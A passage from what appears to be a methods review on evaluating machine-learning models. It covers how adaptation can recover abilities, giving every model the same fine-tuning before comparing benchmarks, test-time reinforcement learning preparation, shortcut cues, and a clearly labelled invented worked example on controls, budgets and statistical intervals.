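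One of the paper's tests shows how easily a newly learned ability can be mistaken for a recovered one. The model received a list of 1 to 12 made-up words, and an arbitrary table assigned one of three answers to each length. With constant vectors, the model scored 93% to 100% on lists of new words. The researchers treat this as a success for their principle, because a linear probe could already recover the answer from the unadapted model with 87% to 97% accuracy. But the probe had also trained on the answers, so it had learned the table too. The unadapted model may well have encoded the list's length, but it can't have encoded which answer the table assigned to that length. The new lists presumably had the same 12 lengths as the training lists, so the learned table would be enough to answer them. Leaving some lengths out of training would be a better test.

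The probe is more useful for predicting what a constant vector can't learn. Both the probe and the vector scored close to chance (33%) when the answer depended on the total number of letters or the number of vowels. On the vowel task, however, a large LoRA reached 55% and 52% on two of the models, compared with 37% and 36% for the constant vector, so it had learned something that the vector could not supply. If LoRA clearly outperforms a constant vector on new inputs, that may therefore be a sign of new learning.

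### Earlier checkpoints as a control

A constant vector can also fail when the model has part of an ability. The developer of the language model OLMo-2-7B has published many checkpoints from its pretraining, so Gröger and colleagues could use an early one much like the control that never had the ability. They trained it to answer in languages written in 42 non-Latin scripts, with 160 examples per script, and counted a script as learned if it appeared in most of 40 new answers.

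| Pretraining so far | Full LoRA | Only LoRA's shared part | Constant vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion tokens | 40 to 42 scripts | 0 | 7 to 8 |
| 105 billion tokens | 42 | 37 to 40 | 38 to 41 |

The authors conclude that the capacity formed between the two checkpoints. Full LoRA gives nearly the same results at both, so an ordinary adaptation test would not have detected the change.

It is less clear what the earlier model lacked. With two sample answers in the prompt and no training, it already produced 6 to 13 of the scripts, so it had at least some of the ability. The score also records only which script appears, so a model can score well by filling an answer with Thai characters without writing good Thai. LoRA may have taught the early model to produce the characters, or it may have activated an ability that the model had already learned but that no constant vector could activate.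 Comparing how quickly LoRA learned each script at the two checkpoints would help decide between these explanations.

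## Giving every model the same preparation before comparing them

The adaptation tests described so far mostly help explain why one model failed. Comparing models raises another problem, because some have had more training than others on tasks like those in the benchmark. One model may beat another on GSM8K because it is better at maths, or because its developer trained it on more school maths problems.

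*Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a small language model, LoopLM, with Ouro-1.4B, which trained on 25 times as much text. LoopLM did worse on every benchmark except GSM8K. LoopLM's training data had included GSM8K's training problems, so the paper warns readers not to give such comparisons much weight.

Developers prepare models for benchmarks by adding questions and answers to the pretraining data, rewriting ordinary text as questions, or choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from contamination, such as the leaks described in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, because the model need not have seen any test items.

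Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider the practice acceptable, or at least impossible to prevent, since developers seldom publish their training data. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The equivalent for language models is to give them all the same large amount of practice before the test.

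### Older and newer models after the same training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided them into models trained before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention this kind of practice at about that time. Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so the researchers fitted an equation that allows for this:

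accuracy = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

Here *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c* is the point on the log scale at which models start to do better than guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data and fitted the equation again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, the general knowledge exam, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. They also tested the models on ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, each in two formats.

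| Benchmark and format | Gap between newer and older models, before | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, likeliest answer | 0.1 | – |
| ARC, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, likeliest answer | 1.2 | – |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models led by a wide margin in four of the rows, and equal training removed nearly all of that lead. The gaps of 1.4 points or less are not statistically significant, and the remaining half-point gap on MMLU favoured the older models.

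ARC and HellaSwag questions can be asked in two formats. In the usual one, researchers calculate which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. In the other, the model sees all four options and picks a letter. The questions are the same, so memorised answers should help in both formats. The newer models did better than the older ones only when they had to pick a letter, which suggests that practice had made them better at multiple-choice tests but not at science.

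New or secret questions don't remove this advantage. The newer models also led by about 1.5 points on both GPQA, whose creators restrict access to the questions, and MuSR, which was then too recent for much contamination. Both leads disappeared after the same fine-tuning.

The researchers checked the method on a gap whose cause they knew. They fine-tuned copies of the older models, and the copies then beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they gave both groups the same further training, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

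Equal training also changed the ranking of individual models, which moved by 4.8 places on average on MMLU and by 16 at most. Before this training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 models, and the Pythia models, an older research series, did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families scored about equally for the same computing power.

The adjustment worked less well on two harder benchmarks. The newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in MATH, and remained statistically significant. MMLU Pro questions have ten options, while most of the training questions had four. When the researchers cut the options to four, the adjustment reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. The mismatch in format is therefore a plausible explanation, but a sceptic about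 newer models could explain away any remaining lead by blaming the training data.

The method assumes that practice eventually stops helping. Once every model has trained to that point, a model that practised before the experiment no longer has an advantage. If practice keeps helping, the models remain unequally prepared even after the same training.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some benchmarks, small models score no better than guessing, but scores rise quickly above a certain model size. Researchers call the abilities behind these jumps emergent. These abilities matter for forecasting because they can't be predicted from tests of small models.

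Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on practice examples reduces the amount of pretraining a model needs to do better than guessing on MMLU. Without fine-tuning, the older models reached this threshold at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining, roughly the amount used for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they reached it at 5.6 × 10²⁰, which is closer to the amount used for the Pythia model with 410 million. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of pretraining compute also fitted much better after fine-tuning, with an R² of 0.95 instead of 0.63.

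Much of the apparent jump on MMLU may therefore have come from models learning to handle the format without being taught. One earlier explanation for such jumps was that accuracy gives no credit for a near miss, but the jump on MMLU remained when the researchers used a score that does. Their result covers two benchmarks in detail and doesn't show that every sudden ability has this cause.

### Train-before-test on 24 benchmarks

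Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same idea to many more tasks. They took 61 models from six families, none with more than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks in areas such as language understanding, science, maths and medicine. For each pair of model and benchmark, they did the following:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on the benchmark's own training set, using up to 50,000 examples and five passes.
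2. Repeat this with three learning rates, and keep the version that does best on separate validation questions.
3. Test that version on the benchmark's test set.

This took 1,464 fine-tuned models. If fine-tuning did not help, which happened mostly with very small models, they used the original score.

They judged the method by how well the benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models. Their measure, Kendall's τ, looks at every pair of models and checks whether two benchmarks put the same one ahead:

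τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The average over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.52 without preparation and 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ordered 24% of model pairs differently without preparation and 12% with it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

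The choice of benchmarks probably had little effect on this result. The researchers left out five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve on them with fine-tuning, and this may make train-before-test look better. They also left out one whose ranking of the unprepared models conflicted with nearly all the others, which makes the unprepared scores look better.

The range of model sizes matters more, because a model with 14 billion parameters will beat one with 70 million on almost any test, and such easy comparisons raise the agreement. The appendix gives results for models of similar size.

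| Parameters | τ without preparation | τ with the same preparation |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Preparation increased agreement between benchmarks in every group, but sometimes only slightly. For two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks agree on the better one about 64% of the time with preparation and 60% without, compared with 50% by chance. Someone choosing between models of this size still needs a benchmark close to the intended task.

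### Does agreement show that the scores are valid?

Rankings can agree perfectly across benchmarks and still be useless. Ranking the models by file size, for example, would give the same order on all 24 benchmarks. Higher agreement after preparation could mean that preparation removed the effects of incidental differences in training data, or that it erased real differences between models, such as one model's greater knowledge of medicine.

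Zhang and colleagues report two further findings that support the first reading. One concerns perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They measured it on Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts and StackExchange questions, all written in 2025, after the models' release. Agreement between the perplexity rankings and the benchmark rankings was 0.48 before preparation and 0.74 after the models had been fine-tuned on each kind of text and each benchmark.

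The agreement between pretrained models' perplexity before fine-tuning and their benchmark rankings afterward was 0.78. Fine-tuning can't have affected the earlier measurement, so the later rankings must partly reflect something the models already had. For models that their developers had trained to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51, probably because that training makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

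The other finding comes from principal component analysis, used here to give each model a single number that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible. This number explained 70% of the variation across the 24 benchmarks without preparation and 86% with it, or 93% among the Qwen models alone. It is higher for models pretrained with more computing power. Zhang's blog post *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* leaves open what the number represents, since data quality and model design may also contribute.

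Size could explain much of both findings, because larger models usually have lower perplexity and higher scores. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) held size constant by making 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model, varying the pretraining data and method. When they used perplexity to predict which of two versions would do better after fine-tuning, they were wrong in more than 60% of cases on each of the three kinds of task, which is worse than chance.

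That comparison may understate how useful perplexity is, because some of the versions had learned to fill gaps in a text instead of predicting the next word, and ordinary perplexity measures only next-word prediction. A perplexity score based on filling gaps was right 61% to 70% of the time. Still, the 0.78 for models of all sizes is a poor guide to choosing among models of one size.

Giving every model the same training can also erase real differences between them. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 models of 16 million parameters each, whose perplexities after pretraining ranged from 89 to 384. After full fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language tasks, all scored between 50.0 and 53.1. Five models with random weights and no pretraining scored 50.9 to 52.6 after the same fine-tuning, so the test could not detect whether a model had been pretrained.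 Using a thousandth of the fine-tuning data spread the scores out, from 30.5 to 37.3 in the five models tested this way, but still did not recover the original ranking.

The high agreement between benchmarks is good evidence that the 61 larger models still differed in general ability after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had erased all their differences, only noise would have separated them, and the benchmarks would have stopped agreeing.

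The average τ, which measures how well benchmark rankings agree, is weaker evidence about specialised strengths. Suppose one model knows more medicine because its developer included more medical textbooks in its training data. If training every model on 50,000 medical exam questions brings the others up to its level, the rankings will agree better, but the preparation will have removed a real difference. If the others stay behind, the difference was too large for brief training to remove. The average τ can't show which of these happened, so a researcher who cares about a particular skill should look at the models' scores on that skill after preparation, and at how much training the others needed to catch up.

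### Preparing a model with one labelled example

Many benchmarks have no training set on which to fine-tune every model. Where one exists, the models' scores may still depend on which examples it contains. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the source.

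An alternative proposal is to use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The procedure has two stages and needs only one question with a known answer.

1. The model answers the labelled question 32 times. Correct answers earn a reward. Repeating this teaches the model what kind of answer the benchmark expects.
2. The model answers each of the benchmark's test questions 32 times, without access to the right answers. Whichever answer comes up most often counts as correct, and every response that matches it earns a reward.

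Suppose 20 of the 32 responses to a question give the answer 36. Training then makes 36 more likely, whether or not it is correct. This helps if the model's most common answer is correct, but otherwise it reinforces a mistake.

When Wang and Heckel repeated the procedure with three different labelled examples, accuracy on MATH500 varied by less than one point. Comparing this with the 16-point difference between the four training sets is somewhat unfair, because all three examples came from the benchmark itself and the training sets came from elsewhere. Wang and Heckel also measured the 16-point difference on a single model. If the choice of data raised or lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, the ranking would not change.

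The main experiment compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model, with versions that other groups had trained further to improve mathematical reasoning. Those versions averaged 27 points higher in published scores. After all the models went through both stages, the gap almost disappeared, and the original model beat several of the improved ones. The distilled versions, which were trained on the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept their lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task, while learning from a stronger model can add lasting ability.

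The scores before preparation came from earlier papers, so part of the 27 points may reflect differences in prompts and settings. A smaller comparison based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model suggests the same.

| | MATH500, published | MATH500, prepared | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6% | 40.5% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| Version trained for reasoning | 50.0% | 46.3% | 14.7% | 12.5% |

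Most of the gap closed because the original model improved. But the reasoning version's scores fell on both tests, which preparation should not cause. Either the training harmed it or the new testing conditions were harder. Testing every model under the new conditions before preparation would have shown which.

Wang and Heckel's interpretation is also open to question. Several of the improved models got their skills from reinforcement learning on maths problems, and the preparation is a short version of the same training, which may be why the original model caught up. If so, the gains take little training to reproduce, but a model that solves more problems without the preparation is still better at solving them. In Wang and Heckel's favour, one labelled answer and the model's own votes contain little new mathematics, so the original model probably already had most of the ability, in the sense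 discussed in the previous section.

### Training on the test questions

Training a model on the test questions could cause overfitting, even without the answers. To check for this, Wang and Heckel randomly split MATH500 into two halves of 250 problems, trained each model on one half and tested it on both. The models scored almost the same on both halves, with only a slight advantage on the half they had trained on.

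This is good evidence that the models did not memorise particular questions. It can't rule out benchmark-specific fit, because both halves come from the same benchmark and share its style. Spiesberger and colleagues found this kind of fit on MuSR. Testing the prepared models on a maths benchmark they had not practised on would be a stronger check.

The clinical experiment shows how much preparation can matter on an unfamiliar task. In MIMIC-CDM, a model reads a patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and scan reports, and names the diagnosis. Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9% unprepared, which is worse than guessing, and 42.3% after both stages. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Two small Qwen3 models reached about the same accuracy as doctors had in an earlier study.

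Such scores are a poor basis for judging whether a model is ready for a hospital, because the models had practised on the test cases and received all the information at once. Doctors usually have to decide which examinations to order. Wang and Heckel did not test the version of the benchmark in which the model must choose the examinations.

The labelled example was essential here. Without it, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25%. Majority voting rewards responses that match the most common answer, so a model can maximise its reward by always giving the same one. Researchers using this method should therefore check how often the prepared model gives each answer. Voting also suits only tasks with short answers that a program can compare, so Wang and Heckel don't recommend it for writing code.

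Where this preparation works, it is fairly quick. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, preparation and testing together took 6.6 times as long as testing alone, while supervised fine-tuning on a large maths collection took about 32 times as long.

### Shortcuts shared by the training and test sets

Equal preparation removes differences in how much practice each model has had, but models can still rely on a shortcut that works in both the training and the test set. Fine-tuning every model on the original cat-and-dog photographs, for instance, gives them all the same chance to learn that indoor means cat. Their rankings may then agree very well on other photographs with the same pattern, but the scores will still be poor evidence of which models can recognise a cat outdoors.

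*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes a bias in VSI-Bench, which tests whether models understand the layout of rooms shown in videos. Its questions come from templates, and the right answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". Training questions made from the same templates have the same bias, so a model can learn to answer "2" without looking at the video or seeing any test question. The paper recommends that designers estimate how easily a model could answer each question without the video, then rewrite those that are easiest to answer that way or vary their answers.

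Preparation can even create the problem, as fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA seems to have done. Giving every model this training before comparing them would have hidden an advantage that CLIP had as released. Majority voting has a similar weakness because it rewards the shortcut whenever most of a model's answers rely on it.

The experimenter can combine equal preparation with cue removal by preparing every model on the same original training set and testing each one on both the original test and a version without the cue. Two models that score 90% on the original test may score 88% and 55% on the changed one. Because both had the same preparation, the difference is more likely to come from the models. A second round of preparation on data without the cue shows whether the weaker model can catch up. If the experimenter uses only cue-free data from the start, the comparison shows which model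 learns the task better from that data, but not which is more likely to rely on the cue when the training data contains it.

### When to report the unprepared score

If nobody will train a model further before using it, its score without further training is the right one to report. This applies to a company choosing a chatbot for its customers and to a safety evaluator describing what a released model does. If a model needs a day of fine-tuning to follow instructions correctly, it won't follow them correctly for a customer who uses it today. Any practice the model had during development is part of the product, so the score should reflect it even if that makes the comparison with other models unfair.

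The prepared score suits a developer choosing a model to fine-tune or a researcher comparing pretraining methods. Unprepared scores are unreliable for both purposes. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared billion-parameter models pretrained on different data mixtures. The correlation between accuracy before and after fine-tuning averaged 0.59 across 20 benchmarks.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, after the same preparation, newer models were no better than older ones trained with the same computing power. But the newer Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters nearly matched the Llama 2 model with 70 billion, which had used a similar amount of computing power in pretraining. The smaller model is much cheaper to run, so it is an improvement for users even though training was no more efficient.

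The developers of many commercial models don't let outsiders fine-tune them. Putting worked examples in the prompt is a partial substitute. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the average agreement between benchmarks was 0.52 without examples, 0.61 with five examples per question, and 0.76 after fine-tuning.

Potential also depends on what the model will have to do. Most of the 24 benchmarks in that study are multiple-choice. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* that pretrained models' scores on such tests were only weakly related to the quality of their finished versions' open-ended medical advice. A better predictor was how often the pretrained model preferred a good response to one with deliberate flaws. On one set of complicated instructions, this measure correlated at 0.91 with the finished models' scores. However, the developers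 had finished those models in their own ways, so the scores reflect differences in later training as well as in potential.

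## Choosing budgets, controls and sample sizes, with a worked example

The worked example shows how the design choices depend on one another. The test and all its results are invented. Figures from real experiments are cited by source.

An experimenter fine-tunes a pretrained image model to tell cats from dogs, using 20,000 photographs in which every cat is indoors and every dog is outdoors. To remove the background cue from the test photographs, the experimenter cuts out the animals and pastes each one onto a random background, so that half of the cats and half of the dogs are indoors. The experimenter scores the model on these photographs, adapts it on 100 other pasted photographs, and scores it again. A control model, pretrained on photographs without animals, goes through the same steps. Guessing would score 50%.

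| Model | Original, before | Changed, before | Original, after | Changed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained with animals | 92% | 61% | 91% | 88% |
| Control | 92% | 61% | 91% | 66% |

The example tests the claim that pretraining had already taught the model to recognise cats and dogs, and that fine-tuning on the original photographs led it to use the setting instead. Adaptation closes 27 points of the 31-point performance gap, or 87%, while the control closes 5 points, or 16%. Neither model loses more than a point on the original test, so we see little sign that the two versions conflict.

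### Separate photographs for adapting, tuning and testing

The experimenter needs four sets of changed photographs, and no animal should appear in more than one of them.

| Set | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 1,000 pasted photographs | Further training |
| Tuning | 100 pasted photographs | Choosing the learning rate for adaptation |
| Main test | 1,000 animals, each in its original photograph and a pasted version | The scores in the table above |
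| Final test | 1,000 unedited photographs, with half of the cats and half of the dogs indoors | One check at the end |

If the same cat appeared in the adaptation set and the main test, the model could score well by memorising that cat. Near-duplicates within the adaptation set reduce the information it contains, so 100 photographs of ten animals are less informative than 100 photographs of 100 animals. Liu and colleagues avoided near-duplicates on Adversarial SQuAD by drawing their adaptation examples from distinct passages.

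The final test checks for a new shortcut. All the adaptation photographs have pasted backgrounds, so the model might learn to look for the rough edge around the animal and ignore everything outside it. That shortcut would work on the main test but not on unedited photographs. Suppose the model goes from 63% to 85% on the final test, and the control from 62% to 64%. The model has closed 22 of 29 points, or 76% of the gap, so most of its gain doesn't depend on the pasting.

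The experimenter should not use the final test until every other decision is made. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes the risk of using it earlier. In VQA-CP, a set of questions about images, the usual answer to each type of question differs between training and test. Almost all the published methods evaluated on VQA-CP had been designed to do well on that particular test set. A method can do this by exploiting how the answers change, without getting better at understanding images.

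### A curve over several budgets

An adaptation budget of 100 examples is arbitrary, so the experimenter repeats the adaptation with other amounts of data, starting each time from the unadapted model.

| Adaptation examples | Model, changed test | Gap closed | Control, changed test | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | – | 61% | – |
| 10 | 70% | 29% | 61% | 0% |
| 30 | 81% | 65% | 63% | 6% |
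| 100 | 88% | 87% | 66% | 16% |
| 300 | 90% | 94% | 75% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 97% | 86% | 81% |

With 1,000 examples, the control scores nearly as well as the model, so testing only at that budget would have hidden most of the difference, as 3,000 training steps did in the plot-twist experiment. Testing only with 10 examples would have made the model's score of 70% look like a weak recovery. The whole curve shows that the control needs more than ten times as much data to reach roughly the same score, and this supports the claim much better than any single row does.

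Real comparisons can also depend on the budget. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues varied the number of original images used for fine-tuning. On tissue slides from a new hospital, several methods for making models more robust often helped when the models trained on the full set of about 300,000 images. When the models trained on about 3,000 or 15,000 images, the same methods failed to help, with one exception.

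The training sets should be nested, so that the 30 examples include the 10 and the 100 include the 30. Otherwise the score could fall between two budgets merely because the larger set contained less useful photographs. But with nested sets, an unusually good first ten examples will improve every later point on the curve. To deal with this, the experimenter can repeat the whole curve several times, with a new random order of the 1,000 photographs each time.

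One run per budget isn't enough, even with nested sets, as Hoque and Hossain (2026) found in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to pick the one true statement out of three about a picture. They used four training sets of different sizes and later repeated each run with three new seeds.

| Training examples | Error rate, original run | Average error rate, three new seeds |
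|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.9% | 3.97% |
| 2,348 | 3.9% | 4.03% |
| 2,600 | 3.5% | 4.07% |
| 3,000 | 4.0% | 4.07% |

In the original runs, more data seemed to help up to 2,600 examples. The improvement from 2,000 to 2,348 was statistically significant when the researchers accounted only for uncertainty from the choice of test items. With new seeds, the curve was flat. This is unsurprising because the sizes are close together, but the original runs had made a nonexistent trend look convincing.

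The budget should also include the number of training steps, the number of settings tried and the labels used to choose between them, because these also help the model adapt. In the invented test, the experimenter tries four learning rates for each model and picks the best on the 100 tuning photographs. The main result should therefore be reported as using 100 training labels and 100 tuning labels. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) reports that one leading method's performance on eight tasks fell by 2% to 10% when researchers could choose its settings using only the few examples it was supposed to learn from.

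### Why tuning on changed data spoils the zero-shot score

The tuning photographs are for adaptation only. The experimenter should choose settings for the first round of fine-tuning using held-out photographs of the original kind. The zero-shot score is meant to measure how the model performs when nobody has used the changed data to improve it. Choosing a learning rate by its score on pasted photographs breaks that condition, even if the model never trains on them.

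Choosing a setting by its score on the changed test can raise the reported score by several points. Suppose the experimenter tries 20 settings that all score about 92% on the original test, while their scores on the changed test average 61% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the 20 will typically score about 68%. If the differences are due to luck, a new set of photographs or another training run would bring the score back down to about 61%. If they are real, the chosen model is better, but the experimenter needed labels from the changed data to find it. Either way, 68% overstates the score to expect from a model chosen using only the original data.

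*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured this effect for methods that train on several groups of images and are tested on a new group. One of its datasets, Colored MNIST, consists of handwritten digits with colour added as a cue to the label, and the relation between colour and label changes from group to group. The paper compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, which is designed to find features that predict the label in the same way in every group. For each method, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 settings and chose among them in three ways.

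| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training groups | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training group, left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test group | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The two methods tie when settings are chosen without the test group, but invariant risk minimisation leads by almost 12 points when they are chosen on it. The method may therefore be able to ignore colour, but only if someone uses the test group's answers to find the right settings. Across all seven datasets, choosing settings on the test group raised the average for ordinary training by only 1.9 points. The distortion is much greater on data with a planted cue, the kind used in cue-removal tests.

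Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it valid to benchmark a method by choosing its settings on the test group. They ask researchers who do this to label the results clearly and limit how often they consult the test data. They also argue that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings. To find out how much of a method's success comes from a lucky search, they repeated their entire study three times, including the choice of settings, which meant training 45,900 networks.

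### Controls

The invented test uses five controls, each of which addresses a different explanation for the recovery.

| Control | Changed test, before | Changed test, after | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained: random weights in place of pretraining | 52% | 54% | If it reached 88%, the task would be easy to learn from scratch |
| Never had it: pretraining without animals | 61% | 66% | If it reached 88%, general visual skills and 100 examples would be enough |
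| Shuffled labels: the main model adapts to the same photographs with random labels | 61% | 60% | If it rose, getting used to pasted images would explain part of the recovery |
| Oracle: trained on 20,000 pasted photographs | 93% | – | If it scored only 70%, the changed test might be faulty or too hard |
| Irrelevant edit: the animal moved to another background that suits it | 90% | – | If it scored close to 61%, the editing would explain most of the drop |

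As in the letter-counting experiment, the control that never had the ability is a stricter comparison than an untrained network, because beating an untrained network shows only that some kind of pretraining helps.

The irrelevant edit needs no extra photographs because half of the pasted animals already have a suitable background. The model scores 90% on that half and 32% on the other, which average to the 61% in the main result. Pasting alone therefore lowers accuracy by about 2 points, and misleading backgrounds lower it by another 29. The experimenter also asks people to label the pasted photographs, to check that the animals are still recognisable.

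For the shuffled-label control, shuffling the labels of 50 cats and 50 dogs at random will leave at least 60 labels right or at least 60 wrong about one time in 14, and a model can learn from either. It's better to assign the labels so that exactly half are right in each of four groups (indoor cats, outdoor cats, indoor dogs and outdoor dogs). Making fewer than half of the labels wrong would not be an adequate control. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), GPT-2, a small language model, still reached 82.3% on a classification task after training with a random 40% of the labels flipped. Under similar conditions, a larger model, Llama-2, learned the task with some random seeds and collapsed with others, so the shuffled-label control also needs several runs.

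### How many test items

Each of the 1,000 animals in the main test appears in both an original photograph and a pasted one, so the experimenter can tally the model's results pair by pair.

| | Pasted version right | Pasted version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 590 | 330 |
| Original wrong | 20 | 60 |

The model loses 330 animals and gains 20, so the drop is 310 out of 1,000, or 31 points. The pairs on which nothing changes don't contribute to the drop. With *n* pairs, its standard error is

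√(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

which here is √(350 − 96.1) ÷ 1,000, or 1.6 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 31 ± 3.1 points.

If the two tests had used different animals, the interval would have been ±3.5, so pairing helps only slightly here. It helps much more with small drops. For example, a model's score might fall from 92% to 90% because it got 30 animals wrong that it had got right on the first test, and 10 right that it had got wrong. The interval for that 2-point drop would be ±1.2 with paired photographs and ±2.5 with unpaired ones, so only the paired test could detect it.

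The formula assumes that the animals are independent. If the test contained ten photographs of each of 100 animals, the real uncertainty could be much larger than the formula gives.

The interval also applies only to this fine-tuned model. It shows how much the drop might change with a different 1,000 animals, but not if the experimenter fine-tuned the same pretrained model again. This is the right interval for a finished model that nobody will retrain. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret video and images, reports that scores from three runs of one such model had a standard deviation of less than 0.5 points on every task measured. The choice of test items was the main source of uncertainty.

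### How many training runs

Adaptation adds more random variation, because the result depends on the order of the examples and, in many setups, on random starting values. Suppose the experimenter adapts the invented model five times and gets an average score of 88%, with a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. The standard error of the average is 4 ÷ √5, or 1.8 points. With only five runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval is ±5.0 points.

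This uncertainty carries over to the gap closed, which could be anywhere from 22/31 to 32/31 (71% to 103%) even if we treat the other scores as exact. Reporting it as 87% without an interval would greatly overstate the experiment's precision.

More test items would hardly help. Ten times as many animals would shrink the interval for the initial drop from ±3.1 to ±1.0, but the five adapted models would still differ by about as much. The table shows how additional runs help, for the same standard deviation of 4 points.

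| Runs | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±9.9 |
| 5 | ±5.0 |
| 10 | ±2.9 |
| 20 | ±1.9 |

The invented standard deviation is somewhat high but realistic. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports three runs of fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B to reason in Greek, with only the seed changed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method that the researchers had been trying to explain. The weakest run also failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so part of the variation probably came from how well the models followed the format.

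Other recent studies found much less variation:

- *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.8 points over three runs of Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.
- *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) reports 0.9 to 1.6 points on four tasks for a small Qwen3.5 model adapted with LoRA. A different adaptation method reached 7.4 points on another task.
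- *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports 0.62 to 0.97 points on a measure of text overlap, about as much uncertainty as came from the choice of test items.

It is hard to predict where a new experiment will fall in this range. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the same older model, RoBERTa-large, on 13 tasks with five seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.07 points on a large set of question pairs and 18.2 points on a small set of sentence pairs. The very small amount of data used in brief adaptation is a reason to expect more variation, but training set size was only weakly related to the spread in their results.

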